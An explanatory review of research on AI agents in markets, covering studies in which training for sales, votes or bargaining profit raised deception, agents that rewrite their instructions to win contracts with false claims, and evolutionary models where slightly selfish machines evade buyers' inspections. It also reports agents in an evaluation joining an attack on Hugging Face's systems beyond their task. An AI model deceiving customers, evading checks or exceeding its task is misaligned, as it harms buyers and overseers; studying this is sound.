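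GPT-4o then checked the test messages for harm. It looked for sales pitches that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under US consumer law, and for speeches and posts with figures that weren't in the source. It also checked the speeches for populist phrases such as "take back" and the posts for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts. The table shows the results for text feedback, which on average produced slightly more persuasive models. A model that had learned nothing would win 50% of the time.

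| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Harmful messages, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Invented figures: 5.7%, 7.2%; populism: 26.7%, 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Invented figures: 5.1%, 6.4%; populism: 23.0%, 25.0% |
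| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures: 1.7%, 4.8%; unsafe encouragement: 1.6%, 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures: 7.8%, 5.5%; unsafe encouragement: 1.0%, 1.4% |

Across both methods, harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. The two exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which contained fewer invented figures after either kind of training.

The study's headline results make the link between success and harm look tighter than it was. El and Zou's summary pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but these come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively. The rises are also relative, so the largest, 188.6% more disinformation on social media, means that the share of Qwen's posts with invented figures went from 1.7% to 4.8%.

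Lying can't explain most of the extra sales either. Llama's win rate rose by 5.9 percentage points, while misleading pitches rose by only 0.3. Even if every additional misleading pitch had won a sale that an honest one would have lost, lying would account for only 0.3 points of the gain. Unless the judge missed many misleading pitches, the rest came from something else, such as livelier writing. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but hardly sold better. The dishonesty therefore looks more like a side effect of training than the main reason the models sold more.

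### How far can we trust the result?

The gain in persuasion carried over to people. In 925 choices by 38 participants, the trained Llama's pitch won 56.2% of the time. Like the simulated customers, these participants couldn't check the pitches against the product, so the test doesn't show how customers would react after discovering a false claim.

The harm figures are less reliable. Human labellers disagreed with the automated judge on 12 of 100 messages, a high error rate when many of the harms appear in only 1 or 2% of messages. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the characters with short demographic profiles, such as a low-income 27-year-old man living in a city, the models again became more persuasive, but harm rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populism rose every time, while invented figures and unsafe encouragement rose in 5 comparisons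 and fell in 7.

A change in values should also appear outside the task, but El and Zou tested the models only on new items of the kind used in training. They also didn't train a comparison model on a random mix of winning and losing messages. Such a model might have become less truthful too.

*The Moltbook Files* (2026) suggests that some of the decline in *Moloch's Bargain* may come from training on promotional or social media writing, regardless of who wins. Researchers fine-tuned models on either posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or the same amount of text from Reddit. Truthfulness fell by similar amounts with both, as did scores on general questions meant to test whether a model has become harmful in ways unrelated to its training. The result also suggests that the damage can spread beyond the task.

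Both models in the main experiment were small. El and Zou also trained GPT-4o mini on sales and social media, where it usually became more persuasive, but they don't report how its harm rates changed. OpenAI's system rejected the election data as unsafe. No one seems to have published a test of a leading model's honesty after training for market success.

### Training agents to bargain for profit

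Miceli-Barone and colleagues, whose tests of untrained hagglers are described earlier, also ran the closest thing to a replication. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if it made no deal.

When only the buyer knew both sides' limits, training the buyer lowered prices by about 45% of the surplus. When only the seller knew them, training the seller raised prices by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the algorithm. The trained agent's honesty ratings, on the 0-to-4 scale, fell by 0.35 for buyers and by as much as 0.72 for sellers. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average.

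The agents had trained on cheap groceries, but when they traded goods in three higher price ranges, prices moved in the same direction and honesty also fell. This suggests that they had learned a way of bargaining rather than lines specific to groceries. The result doesn't show how they would treat someone outside a negotiation.

The trained agents had learned, in part, to persuade the other side. When the researchers removed the messages and left only the offers, the trained buyer's price advantage fell from 22% of the surplus to 1% in one test. Training can also shrink the total gain from trade. When one model trained in both roles and then bargained with itself, prices shifted in the seller's favour, but more negotiations failed, and the total surplus fell by up to 14 percentage points.

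Businesses will be tempted to train agents for market success because it works. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter agent trained on economic rewards moved from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion and extracted more than twice as much surplus as GPT-5.4. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), which also trains on profit, calls the helpfulness and agreeableness that models get from ordinary training "significant liabilities" in management settings.

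### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also adapt to a market without changes to its weights. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts in 50 scenarios and then revise their own instructions. In one scenario, a client has 5,000 dollars and needs an online shop within 14 days. One bidder would do it for 3,500 dollars but needs 21 days, and the other needs only 10 days but at least 6,500 dollars, so neither can honestly meet both requirements.

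GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor. The client chose a winner from the bidders' statements and never saw their real abilities. The auditor compared each statement with the bidder's real abilities. The agent rewrote its instructions only once, after receiving the result of a session and considering why it had won or lost.

The table averages the six models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the version where the prompt neither allowed nor forbade deception.

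| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Nearly all the agents were already lying before the revision, which made them lie only slightly more but win far more often. The size of the increase in wins is hard to interpret because the two bidders together won only 4 to 12% of the contracts in the first sessions, even though the client's instructions were to name a winner.

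Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that rivals can't displace it once it is common, but a single revision by one bidder can't establish that.

A warning against lying had mixed effects in a smaller test. Some agents revised their instructions after being told not to lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation. With the warning, Gemini won every contract, and a smaller share of its statements contained falsehoods. But Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents without the warning. Their original prompt still allowed deception and, despite the warning, nobody in the market could catch them lying.

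### Training for a stable market

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) trained an agent to make markets work better. They began with two ways that markets of agents can fail.

In the first market, five firms sold an identical product for 365 days. Each unit cost $1, and each firm also paid $2 a day in overheads and a daily tax of 5% on its cash. About 30 customers arrived each day and bought from the cheapest firm they could see. Unlike the sellers that kept prices high together, many of these firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost. When customers compared three firms, 87% of Gemini 3 Flash firms and 67% of GPT-5.4 firms went bankrupt, and the survivors then charged more than three times the unit cost. No Claude Sonnet 4.6 firms failed.

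A "stabilizing" prompt told firms never to sell below cost and not to follow rivals' price cuts. When all five Gemini firms had this prompt, the bankruptcy rate fell to 7%. But when customers could compare all five firms, more than 65% still failed, whichever model they ran on. Firms could fail without selling below cost because customers who saw every price all went to the cheapest firm, and a firm that starts with 500 dollars and sells nothing runs out of money in about 51 days.

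Karten and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the model Qwen 3.5 9B in markets where the other firms ran on an untrained copy. Every firm had the stabilizing prompt at first, but fewer had it as survival improved. During training, the share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87%. Among firms without the stabilizing prompt, it rose from 0% to 68%, so a firm that held its price also helped its rivals. However, these training markets lasted only 32 days, and if firms started with the same 500 dollars, one that did nothing would have survived.

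It is less clear that customers gained. Prices settled at about $2. If the firms shared 30 customers a day, overheads would add 33 cents per unit, so a price of $1.33 would cover all costs except the tax on cash. The researchers' overall score counts bankruptcies, price swings, fraud, market survival and profit, but not how much customers pay, so an agent could do well on much of it by keeping prices high. Training raised the model's score from 0.47 to 0.79, above Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.60 and GPT-5.4 at 0.38.

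The second market had 12 sellers of used cars and 12 buyers. The researchers instructed one fraudster to run three, six or nine of the sellers and advertise poor cars as better ones. When buyers' reviews ruined a fake seller's rating, the fraudster replaced that seller with a new identity. With nine fake sellers, 10 to 17% of buyers' spending went to the fraudster. In a market with six fake sellers, a sceptical prompt cut the fraudster's share of spending by about 30%.

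Training raised the buyer's fraud detection rate only from 88% to 92%, although the number of fake sellers rose from three to about seven during training. The reward gave 40% of its weight to detecting fraud, 30% to the buyer's own gain and 30% to the health of the market. The buyer mostly learned to protect its principal, which doesn't require concern for anyone else.

### What the reward pays for

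In these studies, agents' behavior changed with the reward, but what training did not measure also mattered. Suppose an honest pitch wins 50% of sales and an exaggerated one wins 55%. If training counts only sales, the exaggerated pitch scores higher on average. If the trainer also checks 5% of sales and scores each exaggeration it finds as −1 instead of 1, the exaggerated pitch averages 0.55 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.495, slightly less than the honest pitch's 0.50. Neither El and Zou's audience nor Ying and colleagues' client made any such check.

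*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) trained the same model in opposite directions. The agents worked in customer service for companies that would gain by denying customers a refund or other benefit. The researchers first checked that the agent knew what the customer was owed, so that they wouldn't count ignorance as lying. Without extra training, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied under this incentive, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of the cases.

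The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on those of its own dialogues in which customers got what they were owed. Its rate of lying fell from 51% to 40%, even though the reward depended only on the outcome, not on what the agent said. Training in the company's favour raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. This evidence against the idea that any training for profit makes a model dishonest is not strong, because only 10% of the original dialogues had ended the way the company preferred, which gave the model less to learn from.

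A reward can also worsen behavior that it doesn't measure. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), agents answered arithmetic questions, and copies of successful agents replaced bankrupt ones. When the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When it charged only for the length of the agents' output, accuracy fell to 10%, because agents that wrote less also skipped the working they needed to answer correctly.

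## Are prosocial agents driven out of the market?

The mix of sellers in a market can change even if no seller learns anything. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were aiming for. The survivors may look as if they had set out to maximise profit, even if some of them were lucky or copied other firms.

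By Alchian's criterion, a firm survives if it makes a profit, even if it could have made a larger one. The honest sellers in Erlei and Meub's markets would not survive because they lost money, but a considerate seller that gave up some profit and still made money would.

A seller can pass this test and still end up with a small share of the market. Suppose considerate sellers earn a return of 5% a year and selfish ones earn 10%, both reinvest everything, and each group starts with half the market. After 50 years, the considerate sellers' business has grown more than elevenfold, but their market share has fallen to 9%.

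### A trait that nobody priced

In the arithmetic market that Pilgrim and colleagues built, agents could go bankrupt, and the most profitable agents supplied the replacements. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. They didn't know how the market paid them, got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't have raised their profits by planning.

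Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer. In the version that charged for length, it paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. The first agents wrote about 310 tokens per answer, so a typical one lost 210 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. To replace a bankrupt agent, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable agents at random and had a language model write a variation on its prompt.

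The drop in accuracy from 37% to 10% came with prompts that included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every remaining agent descended from a single founder. The rewriting alone doesn't explain the drop. When the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though the rise could be due to chance.

Like accuracy, a prosocial disposition could disappear from a market that doesn't reward it if acting on it takes effort. For example, a garage's agent might have to check whether a customer needs an expensive repair. The disposition could also spread if it came with a profitable trait. The agents in this experiment never traded with one another, and no customer left after a wrong answer, so the result doesn't show how often real markets would favour bad work.

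### When it pays to be known as fair

Traders who care about others' payoffs sometimes earn more than selfish ones because other people treat them differently. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari developed this idea in the early 1990s. In their approach, people act on their preferences, and a preference spreads when the people who hold it earn higher material payoffs.

In the earlier hiring example, an employer would pay 35 for careful work and 5 for careless work, and taking care costs the worker 10. If employers can tell fair-minded workers from selfish ones, a fair-minded worker gets 35, works carefully and keeps 25, while a selfish worker gets 5. If employers can't tell them apart and pay everyone 35, the fair-minded worker still keeps 25, but the selfish one works carelessly and keeps all 35. Selection therefore favours fair-minded workers when employers can recognise them and selfish workers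 when they can't.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved a more general result in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). When players can see one another's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient in material terms. When they can't, no player in a stable outcome could earn more by acting differently, as if everyone were selfish.

Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel showed in *What to Maximize If You Must* (2007) that in almost every game, some departure from pure payoff-seeking, not necessarily a prosocial one, benefits the player because it changes how opponents play.

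Chassang (2026) points out in *Interactive Alignment* that whether others can see an AI agent's preferences is a design choice. For instance, a business could publish its agent's prompt. But as with the goals that Erlei showed to customers, this helps only if others can trust what they see.

### Which agent would a principal choose?

People can't easily change their own preferences, but a principal can choose an agent's. Economists study this choice as strategic delegation. John Vickers (1985) and later Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) showed that a firm's owners can profit by giving its manager a goal other than profit, provided rivals know about it.

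In the ultimatum game, a responder's agent with a higher α holds out for a larger share, so a principal who could show the proposer this value would choose a high α. A proposer's agent with β above 0.5 would give away half the money, so its principal would choose a lower β. Principals would therefore choose nearly the opposite of a generous agent, one that minds having less than the other player but doesn't mind having more.

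Tough agents can also pay off when sellers compete. The two sellers who face a price of 12 − Q, where Q is their total output, each produce 4 and earn 16. Suppose one of them switches to an agent that counts every dollar the rival earns as a dollar lost. This agent produces 6. The rival's selfish agent knows this and cuts its output to 3, and the price falls from 4 to 3. The first seller now earns 18 and the rival earns 9.

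An agent that valued buyers' gains a third as much as its principal's profit would do exactly the same. So a principal who cares only about profit might choose an agent that cares about customers, though a spiteful agent would work just as well.

If the rival doesn't know about the switch and keeps producing 4, the price falls to 2 and the spiteful agent earns its principal only 12. The rival's profit falls further, to 8. Selection could still favour the spiteful agent if the two sellers compete for the same investors, because investors may care which seller earns more.

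Suppose both principals can choose how their agents value the rival's profit. In equilibrium, each chooses an agent that treats a dollar earned by the rival as a loss of 33 cents. Each agent produces 4.5 units, the price is 3, and each principal earns 13.5. Buyers gain from this, but both principals would have earned more with ordinary selfish agents.

The result changes when sellers of similar products set prices, because one seller's higher price encourages the other to charge more too. Suppose a seller's sales are 12, minus twice its own price, plus the rival's price, and production costs nothing. Two selfish agents charge 4 and earn 32 each. If one principal switches to an agent that values the rival's profit at 26% of its own, that agent charges 4.29, the rival raises its price to 4.07, and the principal earns slightly more, about 32.1. In this example, selection by principals favours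 agents that are kind to a competitor, and buyers pay higher prices as a result.

### The farming game

In these examples, an agent can gain from its disposition because others respond to it. Chassang studies a harder case in which AI agents produce everything and humans can give them nothing in return.

Half of the farms in his game grow barley and half grow hops. In each round, every farm first chooses what to plant. Barley and hops farms then meet in random pairs, and each can see the principles the other follows before deciding whether to trade. If both agree, they turn their crops into beer. Finally, each farm chooses how much of its beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Some farms die every round, and the surviving farms win the vacant places with probabilities proportional to their investment. A new farm inherits the principles of the farm that won its place.

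Sending beer to humans therefore always costs a farm some growth. The replicator equation describes what this does to a large population:

dμ/dt = μ · (f − f̄) / f̄

Here μ is the share of farms of a given type, f is that type's fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness of all farms. A type's fitness is the average amount of beer its farms invest in expansion. Types with above-average fitness grow and the others shrink.

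Suppose every trade produces one unit of beer per farm. 90% of farms are altruists that send half of their beer to humans, and 10% are selfish farms that send nothing. If everyone trades with everyone, altruists have a fitness of 0.5, selfish farms have a fitness of 1, and the average is 0.55. The selfish farms' share initially grows at a rate of 82% per unit of time, while the altruists' share shrinks at 9%. The selfish farms always invest twice as much as the altruists, so they eventually take over.

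### Refusing to trade with selfish farms

Norm enforcement might stop selfish agents from driving out prosocial ones. Suppose all farms send half their beer to humans and refuse to trade with any farm that doesn't. A lone selfish farm then has no trading partner, can't make beer and dies out.

But the population can break down in two steps. First, tolerant farms appear, which share their beer and trade with anyone. Nothing removes them, because they do just as well as the enforcers, and they do better if they meet a selfish farm, because they gain a trade that an enforcer would have refused. Once there are enough tolerant farms, selfish farms can find partners and spread.

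The enforcers could also refuse to trade with tolerant farms. This protects the rule against trading with selfish farms, but nobody punishes a farm that stops checking for tolerant partners. Another rule could punish that, and so on. Chassang proves that any finite chain of such rules has the same weakness, because nobody punishes farms that break the last one. A farm that drops the last rule does at least as well as before, so the population doesn't return to where it started. An all-selfish population, by contrast, is stable because any rare farm that shares or turns down partners grows more slowly.

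His solution is a rule that refers to itself. Farms share with humans and refuse to trade with any partner that doesn't follow the whole rule, including this refusal. A farm that drops any part of the rule loses its trade with everyone who still follows it.

Newcomers without the full rule can trade only with one another, so if they make up a share ε of the population, their fitness is at most ε. The enforcers' fitness is (1 − s)(1 − ε), where s is the share of beer they send to humans. With s = 0.5, the enforcers grow faster as long as the newcomers make up less than a third of the population.

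### Why the stronger rule can still fail

That result assumes a very large population and a single small group of newcomers. Chassang also considers a finite population in which mutations keep happening. The share of selfish farms can then rise above one third by chance, after which they grow faster than the enforcers.

The enforcers can come back in the same way, but it is much harder for them, because they need to reach two thirds. With N farms, the chance that a single selfish newcomer's descendants take over a population of enforcers is

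1 / (2 − s)^(N−1)

The chance that a single enforcer takes over a selfish population is

((1 − s) / (2 − s))^(N−1)

With s = 0.5 and N = 10, these chances are 2.6% and 0.005%. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the share of time the population spends as enforcers is at most (1 − s)^(N−1). In this example, this limit is 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%.

The bound gets smaller as the population grows, but it applies to the very long run. With N = 50, a selfish newcomer has about a 1 in 425 million chance of taking over. If mutations were rare, a population that started with enforcers could therefore keep them for an extremely long time.

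Chassang's remedy is to make the enforcers pragmatic. While they are few, they trade with anyone and share nothing. Once they make up half the population, they trade only with their own kind, and they start to share with humans only when their majority is large enough to make up for the growth they lose by sharing. With s = 0.5, that takes at least two thirds of the population. Under this strategy they never grow more slowly than selfish farms, and Chassang proves that, with rare mutations, the population spends at least half its time made up entirely of pragmatic enforcers.

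The figure can be much higher than half. In one calculation, Chassang assumes that sharing begins at 85% and reaches its full level at 95%. With ten farms and these thresholds, the formula in his proof gives about 99% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the unconditional enforcers. The drawback is that humans get nothing from pragmatic enforcers while those enforcers are in the minority, because they then behave exactly like selfish farms.

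### One hundred farms run by a language model

Chassang then had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna run 100 farms for 100 rounds, and repeated this ten times for each starting constitution. Every constitution included rules to return at least 50% of the farm's beer to humans and to avoid rotten seeds. The enforcers' version added a rule against trading with partners who didn't commit to returning at least 40%, and the norm enforcers' version also had the rule that refers to itself.

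The pragmatic version had all of these rules but relaxed them in bad times. A farm could return 30% if its partner didn't share, and it became less strict about partners when the average share of beer going to humans fell below 40%. The pragmatic farms therefore never stopped sharing entirely, although under the theory they would have.

Forty farms died and were replaced each round. Each farm also had a 25% chance of having one principle rewritten. Every farm then revised its whole constitution based on the latest results. The constitution could hold only ten principles and was the farm's only memory, so moral commitments competed for space with notes about which seeds grew best.

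| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Norm enforcers sent humans a larger share of the beer than ordinary enforcers did, but hardly any more beer in total, because they turned down so many trades that would have produced beer. Pragmatic enforcers turned down about as many trades as norm enforcers, but still sent humans roughly a quarter more beer than either of the other two types.

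None of the constitutions lasted. The altruists, enforcers and norm enforcers all started with a rule to give at least half, but by the last 20 rounds they were giving about 6% on average. Farms usually weakened the rule, added conditions to it or replaced it with advice about growth and seeds, and seldom dropped it all at once.

The four constitutions ranked in the same order with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. With GPT-5 mini, pragmatic enforcers again did best, but norm enforcers did worse than ordinary enforcers in one of two versions. Chassang ran each version only once with GPT-5 mini.

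It is harder to tell how much of the decline came from selection because Chassang, unlike Pilgrim and colleagues, didn't run a version in which farms died and spread at random. The farms' revisions could have gradually removed the commitment to humans even if generous farms had grown as fast as selfish ones. The enforcers' constitutions also mentioned sharing with humans in more than one principle, so they could lose one mention and keep another. Part of the enforcers' advantage may come from this repetition rather than from their refusal to trade with selfish farms.

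All the versions assume that farms can read one another's real principles. Chassang acknowledges that this is a strong assumption, because even when a company publishes its model's constitution, outsiders can't easily check that the model applies it to every decision. He also notes that agents can discipline one another only if production stays spread among many of them. For example, a boycott wouldn't hurt a farm that could grow its own barley and hops.

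### Small departures that buyers can't detect

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Ely and Szentes ask whether market prices could restrain selfish machines while humans still own the firms. In their model, machines make copies of themselves and goods for people. In the efficient economy, each machine makes one copy to replace itself and uses the rest of its output for goods. A machine that makes more copies spreads faster but leaves less for people.

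If buyers can see exactly how each machine is programmed, every type can have its own price. Buyers can refuse to pay for machines that copy themselves too much. The firms that own these machines then have no reason to give them enough electricity to outgrow the others, so the efficient economy can be stable.

The result changes if buyers see only a slightly inaccurate count of how many copies a machine made. Suppose the count can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, and the likelihood of an error falls linearly with its size, reaching zero at 0.1. A machine that makes 1.05 copies on average then has a 12.5% chance of a count above 1.1, which no normal machine could produce. If buyers scrap all its copies when that happens, its line shrinks by about 8% per generation. But a machine that makes 1.01 copies on average has only a 0.5% chance of such a count, so its line grows by about 0.5%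 per generation even if buyers respond the same way.

However accurate the count is, a small enough departure will go undetected. Ely and Szentes prove that, as a result, in the only stable equilibrium machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

The proof requires errors near the maximum to be very rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine that makes 1.01 copies would have a 5% chance of being detected, and its line would shrink if buyers scrapped the copies. The general warning still seems sound, because an inspection that catches sellers who cheat every customer may miss those who are only slightly less generous than they should be.

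### Who does the selecting?

Some critics doubt that these evolutionary models describe AI development at all. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies would favour selfish AI systems. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some reproduce more than others because of those differences, and offspring resemble their parents.

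Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI systems may meet these conditions. But dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by deciding which ones reproduce. Boudry and Friederich think that AI systems are similarly domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and withdraw. Selection for selfishness would require AI systems to reproduce without human control.

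Boudry and Friederich also deny that market competition has to make a technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers wanted safe flights and regulators demanded them. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses than an aeroplane and its inner workings are harder to understand.

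Their comparison is less reassuring about agents that trade. They point out that some breeders want aggressive dogs, and that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". The principal usually selects a trading agent, as a breeder selects dogs, and may want it to be honest with the principal and ruthless with everyone else. Passengers reward safe airlines because a crash would harm them, but the people who live downstream of a polluting garage don't choose which garage drivers use.

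In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry adds that a language model gains nothing from deceiving people once it is in use, because how well it deceives doesn't affect whether it is copied. That may be true of a general chatbot, but it is less true of a sales agent whose owner keeps copying whichever prompt or trained version sells the most.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" settings, where people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, where selection comes from an open environment. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they write that both they and Boudry consider uncontrolled evolution a serious threat but disagree about how close it is. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and his co-authors want AI reproduction to stay under complete human control.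 Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators would first need a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve.

A disposition can also spread between agents without any of them reproducing. During a capability evaluation at OpenAI in 2026, about 700 agents took part in an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents shared discoveries on a message board, and Chassang describes later agents adopting earlier ones' methods and mistaken beliefs about the task. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside its task but that it should continue because its "peers" were doing it. Another called the attack unethical and refused. Boudry and Friederich consider this kind of copying between agents a reason why natural selection is a poor model of AI development. Copying also means that a considerate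 agent may not stay considerate, even if nobody replaces it.

### Humans who reward helpful systems

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), humans can help AI systems recover from failures, a feature that Chassang's farms didn't need. The model follows competing lineages, each consisting of copies that share the same weights and infrastructure. A copy can use all its resources to replicate or give up a fraction c of them to help humans.

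Occasionally a shock, such as a failure of shared hardware, hits every copy in a lineage at once. Humans then restore some of the copies and try to favour those that have been helpful. Helping humans therefore slows a lineage's growth in normal times but improves its chance of being restored after a shock. If lineages can't recover by themselves and humans never restore unhelpful copies, a lineage that never helps dies out at the first shock.

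If humans provide only this help after shocks, the share of helpful copies that selection favours is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − t)/(2t − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2t − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and never more than one. Here p is the chance of a shock in each generation, and h is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of the humans' ability to restore it. The accuracy t is the chance that humans restore a helpful copy, and they restore an unhelpful one with probability 1 − t.

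Suppose p is 2% and c is 10%. With perfect accuracy and no self-repair, selection favours a lineage in which 20% of copies are helpful. That share drops to about 15% if accuracy falls to 95%, and to zero if accuracy falls below about 86%. Even with perfect accuracy, the share is zero once the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as humans can.

Rewards in normal times work much better. If humans also give resources to helpful copies, again with 95% accuracy, a reward worth about 11% of what a copy normally earns is enough to make selection favour a lineage in which every copy is helpful. The reward makes up for what copies lose by helping, so helpful copies no longer grow more slowly between shocks.

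These results come from a model with invented numbers. Lo and Zhao identify several ways the protection could fail. As the number of AI systems grows, each one could receive less human help. Selection could favour some helpfulness, but too little to stop the human population from declining. Strong penalties for unhelpful systems could favour systems that only appear helpful, if humans can't reliably tell the difference.

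People may also stop checking which systems are helpful. Checking takes effort, and if everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, those who don't check do better than those who do. Checking can last if those who check get enough of the benefit themselves, as when a driver who looks into a garage's record gets an honest repair. Even then, helping is worthwhile for AI systems only if enough people are already checking.

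## Should we rely on agents' values or on market rules?

People who want AI agents to treat others well can work on the agents' values or on the rules of the markets where they trade. Some researchers prefer to rely on rules, because an agent's values can change or give way under pressure. Others have set out to prove that rules can never be enough. A third option is to use rules for conduct that outsiders can observe and values for the rest.

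### Making bad conduct unprofitable

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons not to rely on agents' values. A model may have learned goals that its developers didn't intend. It may break its own principles when they conflict with a goal. And agents that behave well alone may collude when they interact. The researchers therefore propose an institution that monitors agents' behaviour and penalises violations.

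A penalty S reduces an action's value to an agent from u to u − S. A selfish agent obeys the rule when S is larger than anything it could gain by breaking it. In Erlei and Meub's market, a seller saves 4 by billing for the expensive treatment but providing the cheap one. A penalty of 5 would stop this if every case were detected. If only one case in ten were detected, the penalty would have to be above 40, in a market where the highest possible price is 11.

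Pierucci and colleagues set out the rules as a "governance graph", a public chart of the standings an agent can have and what moves it between them. For example, violations could take an agent from active to warned, then fined, then suspended, and good conduct could bring it back. One program looks for violations in public records, and another imposes the penalties. A chart with only two standings, active and suspended, is easier to understand, but an agent would then be suspended for one odd price just as it would for joining a cartel.

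Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. Pairs of agents sold several goods in a repeated Cournot market, where they could collude by dividing the goods between them. The study used six pairings of models, with 90 runs under each condition. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without any rules and in 5.6% with the governance graph. A written ban in the agents' prompts did not reliably reduce collusion.

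The experiment shows that an enforced rule can work much better than an unenforced one. It doesn't compare enforcement with concern for customers, because a ban leaves a profit-seeking agent's goal unchanged. When Erlei and Meub changed the goal, under-treatment almost disappeared. A Cournot market is also easy to police, since everyone can see how much each firm sells.

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that rules are easier to check than agents. With 100 agents, there are 4,950 pairs that might behave badly together, whereas a regulator can check one set of rules once and then monitor 100 agents. This probably saves less work than those numbers suggest, because a monitor looking for collusion still has to compare agents with one another, and the regulator has to review the penalties whenever a new model finds a more profitable way to cheat.

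### Markets designed for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the markets themselves. It suggests keeping agents' trading partly separate from the human economy, perhaps with its own currency, so that a crash among agents would do less damage to the human economy. It cites as a warning the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that many people blame on automated trading.

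They also address the problem that some people have better agents than others, as the people with Opus did in Project Deal. Every user would receive the same amount of currency, and their agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power. Under a test from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, the result is fair if nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Suppose two users start with 100 credits each. One agent buys computing time for 60, and the other buys a data set for 80. If the second user would rather have the computing time and 40 leftover credits, the result fails the test.

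Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets won't make agents equally good at bidding, and that people without agents would have no say. Their designs are proposals, so we don't yet know how real agents would behave under them.

### What a contract can't cover

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that good rules still leave a loss that only agents' values can remove. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired outcome. Such rules are limited when contracts are incomplete, because a contract that can't distinguish between two situations must treat them alike, even if the best action differs.

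In their model, an agent maximises

V = u + λW

where u is its own payoff and W is the total payoff of all the players, including itself. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish. With λ = 1, its own dollar counts twice and another player's counts once, so it values other people's money half as much as its own.

The main theorem's one assumption is that, whatever mechanism the designer chooses, there are some situations in which selfish agents have no equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff. Selfish agents get less than the maximum in those situations and at most the maximum in all others, so their average total payoff is below the average maximum. If every situation has at least a 10% chance of occurring, and any outcome short of the best loses at least 5, the average loss is at least 0.5.

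The theorem's assumption already contains most of its conclusion, so the theorem matters only as much as the assumption is realistic. Huang and colleagues describe two cases where the assumption holds. In one, cheating leaves the same evidence as honest work, so any fine or bonus must be the same for both. In the other, the gain from cheating is greater than the largest possible penalty. The seller who saves 4 by under-treating fits the first case if nobody can prove which treatment the customer needed, and the second if no fine can exceed 3.

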